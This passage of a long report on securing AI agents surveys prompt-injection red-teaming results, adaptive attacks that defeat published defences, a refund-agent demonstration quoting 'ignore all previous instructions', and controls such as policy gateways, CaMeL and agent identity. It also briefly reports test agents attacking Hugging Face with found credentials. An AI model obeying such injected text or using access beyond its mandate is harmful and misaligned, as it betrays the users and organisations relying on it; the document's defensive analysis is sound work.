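The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all had models in the contest. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants could not deliberately favour one company. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives the same main findings and recommends such contests as a way for users to compare models.

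### Where the figure of 90% comes from

Wallsten and Oh Lam mention replies to CAISI that cite attacks defeating published defences more than 90% of the time. The figure almost certainly comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They argue that developers test defences against fixed lists of old attacks, whereas a real attacker studies the defence and adjusts. To see how much this matters, they attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one.

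Most of the defences had reportedly let through almost no attacks. Two of them, which reword the prompt to emphasise the user's task, let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list but more than 95% of the adapted ones. A model trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90% and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON, which runs the model a second time to check for signs of manipulation, let through 76% of attacks, and 95% once the attackers knew how it worked.

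Three details limit what the headline figure shows about agents. Some of the 12 defences were designed mainly against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers from a model, and one test of prompt injection measured only whether an attacker could make a model print a set phrase. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They used different tests for different defences, so they warn against ranking the defences by these numbers.

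The figure of over 90% is compatible with the contest's 0.5% to 8.5% because the two studies measured success differently. Nasr and colleagues let an attacker refine an attack against one defence, then measured how often the refined attacks worked. Dziemian and colleagues included every failed attempt along the way in their success rates. The figure of over 90% is useful to someone who expects a determined attacker with time to prepare, while the contest's rates give a better idea of how much work an ordinary attacker would have to do.

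Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the scenarios, the participants collectively found a successful attack every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. OpenAI's later result with GPT-Red suggests the opposite, though it comes from a different test and a different model. It may no longer be safe to assume that human testers will find more weaknesses than automated ones.

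### One model, six success rates

The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 depends heavily on the method of counting. Besides the contest, Gray Swan ran a benchmark of especially strong attacks, and The Decoder reported the results in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| What the testers counted | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among all contest attempts | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
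| Successes when re-running attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Contest scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) | Dziemian and colleagues |
| One attempt with a very strong attack | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% | The Decoder |

A vendor could correctly quote a success rate of 0.5% and a critic 63%, because the rate depends on how many attempts are counted. A security team therefore needs to ask how many attempts an attacker would get. An attacker who must send a new email each time may get only a few before the recipient notices, but one who controls a website that an agent visits every hour can keep trying all week.

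Repeating an attack raises the chance that it succeeds at least once, but by less than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding. In that case, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 100, but the measured rates are 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some attacks almost never work, however often the attacker repeats them, while others succeed quickly.

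### Results for models of 2026

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, a 31 July 2026 post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, has more recent figures. They give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
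| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Attackers succeeded on a single attempt 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula above would convert 3.1% per attempt to 38% over 15 attempts, almost twice the measured rate, so failures on this benchmark also seem to cluster in particular attacks or scenarios.

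These results are much better than CAISI's 81%, but they come from a different test, and the post does not explain who carried out the attacks or how far the attacks were adapted to each model. CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a reason for caution, since that model also looked much improved until someone designed attacks for it. The ranking within the benchmark is more informative than the percentages. The difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna matters to a company choosing between them, even if both would do worse against a determined attacker.

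Even a very low success rate can let many attacks through if there are enough attempts. If an attacker sent one message to 10,000 agents and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 20 would obey. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about agents that may process thousands of outside inputs a day.

Schneier writes in a post that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A reader commented that the paper Schneier links to is about jailbreaks, and that a model built to keep trusted and untrusted text apart might behave differently. The test results cannot settle this because, as Nasr and colleagues observe, failing to break a defence does not prove it secure.

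TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found attacks typed directly into a chat rarely succeeded against its GPT-5.6 models, but attacks that arrived through tools or outside content succeeded more often. Good chat results therefore do not carry over to agents, and buyers should check which kind of attack a published figure covers.

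### An attack of 2026 in which the model played no part

Li and colleagues describe attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects AI models to a user's own files and to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Discord. One attack, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, did not involve the model and let an attacker run code on the machine hosting the agent after a single click.

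The case fits AWS's list best, since AWS stresses that familiar software flaws still threaten agent systems. The closest group in the joint guidance is design and configuration. CAISI left such flaws out, and Google's two risks both concern something the agent does or reveals, but the agent did nothing here. OpenClaw's users could not have learned of the danger from the success rates above either, because those rates measure how a model responds to hostile text.

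This software bug is still relevant to agent security. Li and colleagues argue that security reviewers have to examine the software people install to give an agent its powers, as well as the agent itself. OpenClaw relies on a central program, the gateway, which connects the assistant to messaging services and other devices. Plugins run inside the gateway with its privileges, and the gateway also serves the web page from which the user controls the assistant. A flaw in a program with that much access can expose the user's files and accounts, however well the model resists manipulation.

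## Controls outside the model and defences inside it

The tests in the previous section showed that a patient attacker can often get an agent's model to follow a hidden instruction, and both AWS and Google plan for this. AWS wants ordinary software around the agent to enforce the limits and treats protection inside the model as a supplement. Google divides the work between ordinary software and AI models, because fixed rules are not sensitive enough to context. The six agencies behind the joint guidance ask for both kinds of protection without ranking them.

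### AWS's security box

AWS writes that "LLMs are probabilistic reasoning engines, not security enforcement mechanisms." A developer can tell an LLM to refuse certain requests or stay out of certain records, but that instruction is only more text in the model's input, and an attacker's text can override it. Because the model can't reliably enforce limits, AWS concludes that any limit that matters must be enforced outside it.

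AWS also argues that controls outside the agent keep it useful. Companies want agents because they adapt to situations nobody planned for, and controlling them only through prompts and training makes them less adaptable. If the limits are enforced outside the agent, the model can plan freely because other software will block any prohibited action.

AWS calls this outside software a security box. It controls which tools the agent can call, how the agent can use them and which data the agent can reach. Every interaction between the agent and the outside world has to pass through the box. A developer can easily break this last condition by accident, for example by sending the agent's email through the box but also letting the agent run code on a machine with open internet access. An attacker who controls the agent can then use code to send data out, bypassing the email rules.

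Controls outside the model can limit what an agent does because the model can't act by itself. AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision*, a post for US public agencies, explains that the model only returns text. A separate program reads the text and decides whether to take an action such as sending an email or deleting a file. That program has all of an employee's files and network access when it runs on their laptop, but it can run with much narrower permissions in a cloud account.

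One part of the box isolates the computer the agent runs on. Many cloud programs run in containers, which keep programs apart but share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let a malicious program escape from its container and take over the host. AWS instead runs agents in micro-virtual machines, small simulated computers managed by the open-source program Firecracker. AWS says these combine the speed of containers with the isolation of full virtual machines. AWS engineers have also proved mathematically that key parts of Firecracker meet a specification.

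Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, shares AWS's distrust of containers. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that it recommended virtual machines to NIST because containers share a kernel.

Isolation does not restrict what an agent does through the tools it is allowed to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which compares defences for businesses, gives the example of an isolated agent with permission to send email. An attacker can make it write a plausible message that contains sensitive data, and the isolation does not stop the agent from sending it.

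AWS has a gateway for this, a single program between all the agents and all their tools. Without one, a company with 20 agents and 30 tools might have to configure up to 600 separate connections. The gateway can also inspect a call's parameters, the values the agent fills in. If the invoice agent from the first section had unrestricted permission to call the email tool, it could write to anyone. A rule on the parameters could allow the call only if the recipient is the supplier and there is no attachment.

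Companies write these rules in Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation policies, and AWS says the enforcement is formally verified. Formal verification can show that the software applies a rule correctly, but not that the company chose the right rule. AWS also lets teams describe a policy in everyday language and review the resulting Cedar version, so how well the rules protect the system depends partly on how carefully someone reads that version.

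AWS says that manipulating the model cannot bypass these controls. This claim is reasonable, but it covers only what the rules forbid. If the rules restrict only an email's recipients and attachments, a manipulated invoice agent can't write to a stranger, but it can still include another customer's prices in its reply to the supplier.

### Google's policy engine and its purchase rule

Díaz and colleagues put a policy engine in much the same place as AWS's gateway. Before an action goes ahead, the engine can check whether the action is reversible and whether it involves money.

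*How Google secures AI Agents* (Chuvakin, 2025) describes an engine that decides whether to block an agent's action based partly on the action's manifest, which lists security properties such as its effects and the types of data involved. For example, a user asks an agent to set up a virtual machine, but a prompt injection makes it try to delete all the databases. The engine identifies the deletion from its manifest and blocks it. The engine does not need to detect the prompt injection, so it would also block the deletion if the attack were of a new kind.

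The purchase rule from the first section works the same way, as three purchases show.

| Purchase | Which limit applies | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Neither | Lets the purchase through |
| $300 | The range from $100 to $500 | Asks the user to confirm |
| $600 | The $500 maximum | Blocks the purchase |

Under this rule, the engine allows a $50 purchase unless another rule applies, though Díaz and colleagues do not discuss that case. The result is the same whether the user or a malicious web page asked for the item. This makes the rule easy to test, but the engine also blocks a $600 plane ticket the user needs and allows a fraudulent $50 gift card.

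The rule is also easy to get around, because an attacker can place twelve orders of $50 and spend $600 without triggering either limit. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* points out that this can happen without an attacker, when an agent places a series of legitimate orders, each below the approval threshold, and nothing compares the total with the budget. A daily spending limit would solve the problem and still be a deterministic control, but the engine would have to track past purchases. Google's design allows for this, since the engine can take earlier actions into account.

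Díaz and colleagues give a harder example, in which an agent reads a document and then sends an email. This is legitimate if the user asked the agent to summarise the document and send the summary to a colleague, but it is data theft if a hidden instruction in the document told the agent to send the contents to an attacker. A rule based only on the sequence of actions can't distinguish these cases, so it has to allow both or block both.

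More detailed rules help somewhat. Google's engine can hold back outside email after the agent has read data from a known suspicious source, but most malicious emails come from sources nobody yet suspects. Treating every outside sender as suspicious would bring back the interruptions that make such a rule impractical for the invoice agent. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that complete policies are difficult to write for a large number of actions, and that a rule can block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one in a situation its writer did not foresee.

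### Google's model-based layer

Google uses AI models for judgements that fixed rules handle badly. One method is adversarial training, mentioned in the first section, which trains a model on examples of attacks. This training often relies on markers in the prompt that show which text comes from the user and which comes from outside.

Li and colleagues explain that these markers cannot guarantee safety because training teaches the model to prioritise some parts of its input, but nothing in its structure prevents it from following the others. Models also tend to give more weight to recent text, which can help an attacker. Li and colleagues consider it promising to label each piece of text by origin in the numerical form the model processes, though this too only reinforces learned behaviour.

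Google's second method uses guard models, its name for classifiers that look for signs of an attack, such as a sentence in an invoice that reads like a command. Li and colleagues warn that most of the alarms from even an accurate guard model can be false, because harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks.

Suppose a company's agent reads 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 contain attacks. A guard model that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will raise about 109 alarms, of which only 9 are real. If the company discards every flagged message, it loses about 100 harmless ones a day. If employees check them instead, the agent saves less time. The guard model also adds a delay at each step, which becomes noticeable in a long task.

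The third method is plan analysis, in which a model estimates how risky the agent's plan is. In the summary example, the model could compare the plan with the user's request and detect that the user never asked for an email. If the estimated risk is high, the system can send the plan for review or apply stricter rules. If plan analysis can only tighten the rules, the ordinary rules still apply when an attacker fools the model. Letting a model's approval override a rule would be much riskier, and Díaz and colleagues do not propose it. They consider model-based defences inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

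### The joint guidance and Microsoft

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations not to rely on a single security mechanism. They want overlapping controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and their recommendations include most of what AWS and Google propose:

- deny lists and other hard limits that agents cannot override
- filters that look for prompt injection in inputs
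- isolation, with high-risk agents in separate domains
- a central policy decision on each request while the agent is running
- a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they start

The agencies say that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, but they do not say which controls to put in place first, so a small organisation has little help in choosing from a long list. The requirement for limits that agents cannot override offers some guidance, because only software outside the model can enforce such limits.

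A deny list blocks only the actions on it, so it allows any harmful action its author forgot to include. An allow list can instead block useful actions that nobody thought to add. Forgetting to block a tool could be dangerous, so the agencies recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions.

The guidance does not say what the second agent should see. If that agent also relies on an LLM and reads the same malicious email, the hidden instruction may fool both agents. It would be safer to show the second agent only the proposed task and the policy, though an attacker may still be able to influence how the first agent describes the task.

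Microsoft's advice on defence in depth includes zero starting permissions and review points fixed in code, both of which would fit in AWS's security box. Microsoft also uses model-based defences, so its position is close to that of the other two companies.

### How far apart AWS and Google are

| | AWS | Google | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Micro-virtual machines | Sandboxing | Segmentation and separate domains |
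| Check before an action | Gateway with Cedar policies | Policy engine | Central policy decision on each request |
| Filters for hostile text | Classifiers, as an addition | Guard models | Prompt injection filters |
| Training against attacks | Not in the four principles | Adversarial training | Adversarial training |
| A model that checks plans or tasks | Possibly in future | Plan analysis | Second agent |
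| What provides the guarantee | Deterministic controls | Deterministic controls | Not ranked |

AWS and Google disagree less than their wording suggests. AWS sells Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which uses small classifiers to screen prompts and responses for problems such as prompt injection. In its advice to public agencies, AWS introduces it at the level of autonomy where an agent starts to act without approval for each step. Google wants hard limits for the worst cases and says models cannot provide them. Google Cloud now offers an Agent Gateway, which lets customers place security controls in the path of an agent's requests, much as AWS's gateway does.

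Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) also told NIST that agents need at least one deterministic layer of control outside the model. Some of these companies sell security products, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Perplexity's view may deserve more weight because it runs agents itself and bears the inconvenience of strict rules. In Perplexity's reply, Li and colleagues say that deterministic enforcement is the most mature kind of defence and already widely used, while input filters and model training are not yet reliable on their own.

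AWS and Google would both use a fixed rule to stop an agent from deleting a company's databases. They differ more on everyday actions, such as replying to a supplier, which is usually harmless but occasionally leaks data. Google would have models help judge such actions. AWS would start with rules on tools and data, and its four principles include little guidance on how to write a rule for an action whose safety depends on context.

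The two companies also differ on how restrictions affect an agent's usefulness. AWS says that the security box is a precondition for getting value from an agent, not a limit on that value. Díaz and colleagues say that traditional restrictions can reduce an agent's usefulness too much. Neither company supports its view with measurements, such as how many tasks an agent completes with and without the restrictions.

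AWS may eventually move closer to Google, because it expects that specialised agents could control what other agents do and replace some of the deterministic limits. This is hard to reconcile with its own argument, since an agent built on an LLM is probabilistic even if its job is to enforce security. AWS adds that such agents would have to prove reliable through experience and evaluation, and that some deterministic limits would probably remain for the foreseeable future.

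### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

The summary example is difficult because the engine has to judge an action after untrusted text may already have influenced the agent's plan. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a research design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by writing the plan before the agent reads any outside text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains that CaMeL uses two models with different jobs.

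In the invoice example, the planning model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to find the supplier's email, look up the March invoice, draft an answer and send it. The second model extracts information from the email, such as the invoice number, but cannot give instructions to the planning model. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and stores the extracted values.

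If the email contains a hidden request for the customer list, only the second model processes it. The program has no step that fetches the list, and the email can't add one.

The attacker may still be able to change a value, for instance by using the email to make the second model return the wrong invoice number or a different reply address. CaMeL therefore attaches labels called capabilities to each value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels against a policy before it calls a tool.

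With labels, a fixed rule can handle many versions of the summary example. When a user asks the agent to email a summary to a colleague, the colleague's address comes from the user, while an attacker's address would come from the document. A policy could allow the first email and block the second, even though the sequence of actions is the same.

The joint guidance recommends a similar approach, though it does not mention CaMeL. It suggests giving agents separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. It also advises developers to define explicit control flows that limit what an agent can plan.

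### What strict designs give up

Some useful tasks require an agent to follow instructions in outside text. A manager might ask an agent to register the company with a new customer by following the steps in the customer's email. The planning model can't write the program in advance because it isn't allowed to read the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts this kind of design to agents that operate a computer screen, calls this a fundamental limitation. Li and colleagues make a related argument that nobody can specify every legitimate sequence of actions for a general-purpose agent in advance, because its users make new and complex requests.

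*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* concludes that policies based on labels are hard to apply to agents that operate a screen. A policy can restrict who may receive an email because the email tool has a clear purpose, but a click might open a photo or confirm a payment. Separating planning from untrusted content still stops an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but false information can influence the values and choices within it.

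*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers some evidence of how much such restrictions limit what agents can do in practice. It describes a programming language for agents that, like CaMeL, tracks where information comes from, and tests an agent written in it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. Realistic tasks were still possible under the restrictions, but some kinds of task worked only with weaker defences. The language requires developers to state each exception openly, so a reviewer can at least see where the protection is weaker. The test covered one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and only some of CaMeL's policies, so the effect on other kinds of work could be larger or smaller.

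A company considering a strict design could measure the cost itself by running the same model on a sample of its own tasks, once with the restrictions and once without. If the agent completed 90 of 100 tasks without restrictions and 80 with them, the company would know that the extra security costs it 10 tasks in every 100. It could then look at which 10 they were. Losing the ability to follow instructions from strangers might be acceptable, while losing routine payments probably would not. (These figures are only an illustration.)

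Strict designs can also have security gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, accepts *The LLMbda Calculus*'s criticism of how CaMeL's interpreter labels values. Suppose a program sets a payment's status to "normal" and changes it to "urgent" if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the status stays "normal" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined the result. The multi-agent version has the same flaw because it uses the same interpreter.

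*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also permits what it calls branch steering, in which untrusted data influences which part of an approved plan the agent follows. For example, a plan might tell the agent to pay an invoice if the supplier's email confirms the amount and to open a dispute if it doesn't. An attacker who controls the email can choose between these actions but can't add a third. A developer can therefore limit the harm by making sure that every option is acceptable even if an attacker chooses it, or by requiring approval for those that aren't.

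*Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security, because some features of Python make it hard to prove where information can flow. This might close some gaps, but developers would have to use a less familiar language.

### Google's refund agent

A Google demonstration from August 2026 shows how much depends on the wording of individual rules. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) describe an agent that handles customer refunds. Much like AWS, they argue that instructions to the model are "soft constraints" and that hard guarantees have to come from outside the model.

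In one example, an attacker tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions, refund $10,000 on a $149 order and run a script that prints the host computer's environment variables, which can include secret keys. The demonstration uses three protections: the agent signs each change to the database, a sandbox isolates any code the agent writes, and a gateway checks text and database commands against fixed rules.

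The sandbox uses gVisor, which puts a separate layer of software between the agent's code and the host's kernel. The code has no network access and is limited to 64 megabytes of memory and five seconds of running time. It also runs without the host's environment variables, so there would be little for the attacker's script to steal. The signatures help detect later tampering with the database, but they would not stop this attack, because a tricked agent can still sign a $10,000 refund.

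The remaining defence is the gateway, which checks for exact matches with a list of suspicious phrases. The version of the code in the post would miss the post's own attack. It looks for "ignore previous instructions" and "10,000.00", but the attacker writes "ignore all previous instructions" and "$10,000". The automated test for this kind of attack passes because it uses different wording that matches the list.

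A separate gateway rule blocks any update to the orders table that doesn't contain the text "149.00", so the $10,000 refund fails even though the model has been fooled. This supports checking actions as well as inputs.

However, the same rule would block much of the agent's normal work. Saboo and Dong's agent is supposed to calculate partial refunds after a restocking deduction. With a 15% deduction, the correct refund on a $149 order would be $126.65, which the gateway would reject. Yet it would accept $2,149.00, because that number contains the characters "149.00". Saboo and Dong do not measure how many legitimate refunds their rules would block.

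The code is a simplified example, and these faults are easy to fix. A better rule would read the refund as a number and compare it with the order total in the database. It would still be deterministic, and it would allow $126.65 and block $2,149.00. But it could not check whether the order had arrived damaged, so a dishonest customer could still get back the full $149.

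## Agent identity, permissions and delegated authority

The rules in the previous section only work if the software that enforces them can identify who is making a request. For example, to limit the invoice agent to one supplier's records, a gateway has to identify both the agent and the manager it is working for. Google, AWS, Microsoft and the six agencies behind the joint guidance all want agents to have their own identities. They differ on how to set an agent's permissions, and they say less about where its authority comes from when no user is present.

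### Why a borrowed login is a problem

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it an employee's password or run it under the employee's account. If the manager did this with the invoice agent, the records system would have no way to distinguish the agent's actions from the manager's. If the agent downloaded the customer list, the log would show that the manager had done it.

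NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, describes this kind of sharing as quickly becoming common. Its main objection is about accountability. Banks and health services often need to prove who carried out a transaction in a way that the person can't credibly deny later, which is called non-repudiation. A shared login prevents this, because the manager can always blame the agent.

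The agent also gets all of the manager's access, most of which is unrelated to invoices. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins for this reason and because they make the logs confusing.

Another shortcut is the API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends to a service with each request. The service checks only the key, so anyone who obtains it can use it. NIST warns that such keys often give access to everything a service offers, and that developers leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that an attacker with a stolen key can pass for a trusted agent. Monitoring software trained on the agent's normal behaviour may then not detect the attacker until something clearly goes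 wrong.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber security skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. They also exploited software vulnerabilities, so credentials that were harder to reuse might have slowed the attack without preventing it.

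### One request, from the manager to the database

Existing standards can distinguish the manager from the agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates, and NIST's August post adds a few more. The invoice request could use them as follows.

The manager signs in to the company's identity service through OpenID Connect, a standard way of confirming who a user is. The agent proves its identity separately, using a framework called SPIFFE. A service checks which program is running and gives it a certificate with a matching private key.

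After these two steps, the agent still needs an access token to access any records. It requests one from an authorisation server under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access without sharing a password. Traditional OAuth permissions can be as broad as "read invoices", but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the agent request only one supplier's invoices from March. The server checks that both the manager and the agent may read them, then issues a token that names both.

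The agent sends this token to the records system. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it too. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) prevents this by requiring the agent to sign a short message with a private key for each request. The records system checks the signature against the public key identified in the token, so a copied token is useless without the private key. The records system can also query a separate policy service to determine whether to allow the request.

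The records system may need to query another database to answer. If it forwarded the agent's token, the token could be stolen from any system that received it. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would instead have the records system pass along who made the request and for what purpose, and would help ensure that permissions shrink at each step.

The times and permissions in the table are illustrative.

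| Step | Who is identified | Credential | What it permits | Expires after | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager signs in | Manager | Identity token | Nothing by itself | One hour | Time and method of sign-in |
| Agent starts | Agent | Certificate | Nothing by itself | One hour | Which program, on which machine |
| Agent asks for access | Both | Access token | Reading one supplier's March invoices | Five minutes | Who granted what to which agent |
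| Agent calls the records system | Both | Access token with signed proof | The same, for the key's holder only | One request | The request and the decision |
| Records system queries the database | Both | Transaction token | One lookup | A few seconds | The chain back to the manager |

Suppose the supplier's email contains the hidden request for the customer list, and the model follows it. The agent has to ask for a new token, and the server refuses because the agent's own permissions don't include the list. The manager may well have permission to read it, so the request would probably have gone through if the server had checked only the manager's permissions or if the agent had used the manager's login.

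Thakker treats how long a token lasts and whether the agent holds it as separate decisions. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. A proxy, a separate program that adds the token to the agent's outgoing requests, can keep the agent from ever seeing it. He told Help Net Security that the strongest designs do both, but that companies often set up the proxy badly. If the proxy adds a token to any request the agent makes, a hijacked agent can use the company's access without seeing the token. If all agents share one token behind the proxy, the logs don't show which agent made a request. A short-lived token also offers little protection when a refresh token, which can obtain new ones, is stored beside it.

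### What each body recommends

The joint guidance has the most detailed requirements. The six agencies want developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, an identity with its own keys or certificates. Organisations should keep a trusted registry of approved agents and the roles each may have, and refuse access to any agent or key that is not listed. They should also compare the registry with the agents actually running, because some agents can create sub-agents, and unregistered sub-agents should get no access.

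For privileged calls, the agencies ask for fresh cryptographic proof of identity every time and for just-in-time credentials, which the system issues only when an agent needs them. They also ask for attestation, in which an agent proves it is running the expected code. Attestation would detect an attacker's changes to the agent's software, but not a prompt injection, which leaves the code unchanged.

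They overstate the benefit of mutual transport layer security, in which the programs at both ends of a connection prove their identity. They recommend it "to ensure non-repudiation". It prevents an impostor from joining the connection, but it leaves no signed copy of a request that an investigator could check later. Signing commands, which they recommend separately, would provide one.

AWS asks for machine identities, secure storage of credentials and a way to trace each of an agent's actions back to the user who started it. Díaz and colleagues at Google put more emphasis on the people who control the agent. They say the system must be able to distinguish its human controllers' instructions from any other input, and users must be able to inspect and withdraw the authority they have given the agent.

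Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, part of its identity service, gives each agent a unique identity, keeps a registry of agents, and lets administrators create agents from templates called blueprints. A blueprint sets the permissions and policies for a whole class of agents. Disabling it shuts down every agent in the class at once, which could save time in an attack. But an administrator who makes a blueprint too permissive gives the same excess access to every agent created from it.

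| | Joint guidance | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Own keys or certificates | Machine identity | Distinct, verifiable identity | Agent ID |
| Registry | Required; unlisted agents get no access | Not in the four principles | Not mentioned | Agent Registry |
| Credentials | Expire when the job ends | OAuth and secure storage | Scoped OAuth tokens | OAuth 2.0 tokens |
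| Permissions | By role, narrowed for sub-tasks | By attributes | By purpose and current request | By blueprint |
| Link to people | Recorded grant chains | Chain back to the invoking user | Named controllers | Owners, sponsors and managers |

Microsoft's documentation distinguishes between an agent's owners, sponsors and managers, while Díaz and colleagues refer only to controllers. The distinction is useful because the engineer who can repair an agent is often not the person who should be accountable for its decisions.

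A delegation chain that leads back to a user is only useful if it contains enough detail. NHIMG, an industry site about machine identities, describes a draft specification called AIMS that requires the system to keep a record of who authorised a delegation, what it allows and when it ends. Kotz reports that two industry coalitions similarly advised NIST that the terms of each delegation and the context of the transaction should be open to audit.

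The joint guidance addresses the same issue in one ambiguous sentence, which prohibits "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". This could mean that delegation doesn't need approval if it has a timer and a record. An organisation would be safer requiring approval, an expiry timer and a recorded grant chain.

### Permissions by role or by task

A role is a fixed set of permissions for a kind of job. If the invoice agent has the accounts assistant role, it can read every supplier's records and send email at any time. Task-based permissions would let it read one supplier's records and send one reply, and would then expire.

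Roles are easier to check because a company might have ten of them, and a security team can review each one before any agent uses it. But a role has to cover the most demanding task the agent will ever do, so it allows more than most tasks need. Díaz and colleagues therefore want permissions to depend on the agent's purpose and the user's current intent, "rather than just being statically minimized".

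These recommendations do not explain how software should work out what access a request requires. This is easy for "Answer the supplier's question about the March invoice". But if a manager writes "sort out the problem with this supplier", the agent may need contracts, delivery records or old emails, and nobody can say which until it has started. Booth and colleagues ask, as an open question, how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

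An LLM could read the request and propose permissions, but then the limits on the agent would depend on a model's judgement, which AWS wants to avoid. CaMeL's planning model might still misjudge the request, but it would reduce the risk because it never reads the supplier's email and its plan could also serve as a list of the permissions needed.

Roles and tasks also work well together. The role can set the most that the agent may ever do, and the task can narrow this for each request. An error in judging the task could then give the agent too much access, but never more than its role allows. Díaz and colleagues accept such a ceiling, provided that agents cannot raise it themselves. The joint guidance differs from Google mostly in emphasis, because it also uses both roles and tasks. Its design chapter recommends role-based identity management, and its appendix tells organisations to adjust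 privileges for each sub-task and withdraw them immediately afterwards.

AWS's attribute-based access control is in between. Its rules use facts about the agent, the user and the data. For example, a rule could let an agent working for the accounts department read invoices less than a year old. Nobody has to write a new rule for each task, but a rule can only use facts that the system already records. Booth and colleagues are considering a standard of this type, Next Generation Access Control, which can change policies automatically in response to events.

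None of these methods deals well with answers that combine data, as in Anthropic's example of the agent that worked out employees' salaries. Checking each document separately would not be enough, and Booth and colleagues ask how a system could judge how sensitive such an answer is and whether the user may see it.

### Authority from a user or from the agent itself

Thakker suggests that an agent doing a job for the business should have its own permissions, limited to that job. An agent doing a task for one person should still have its own identity, but each request should also carry the person's identity, and the agent may do only what both it and the person are allowed to do.

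The second part of this test would stop the malicious insider described in the first section, who asked a software-update agent to clean up the firewall logs.

| Action | May the agent do it? | May the insider do it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a security patch installed | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Delete firewall logs | Yes | No | Blocked |

The table assumes that the insider is allowed to request patches, which the agencies' scenario doesn't specify. The test works less well for users with broad permissions. If a senior administrator asks the agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions, the administrator's permissions may cover nearly everything the agent can do, so the agent's own limits provide most of the protection.

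Thakker gives the example of an agent that sorts customers' support tickets for the business. It works for no particular employee, so it runs under its own identity, with permission only to read the queue and change labels and routing. A customer can still write a ticket that tricks the agent, and checking the customer's permissions would not help, since customers have no accounts on the company's internal systems. But because the agent's permissions are narrow, the worst result is a misrouted ticket or a wrong label.

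In another example, an agent changes a company's cloud infrastructure for an engineer. It carries the engineer's identity alongside its own, but proposing a change and applying it require separate permissions. The agent can prepare a change, which then goes through the same review as a change written by a person.

The test is hard to apply to agents that start work in response to an event. When an alert triggers the patching agent from the section on definitions, there is no user token to build on. AWS describes the delegation chain as leading back to "the invoking user", but does not specify in its four principles where the chain should start when there is no such user.

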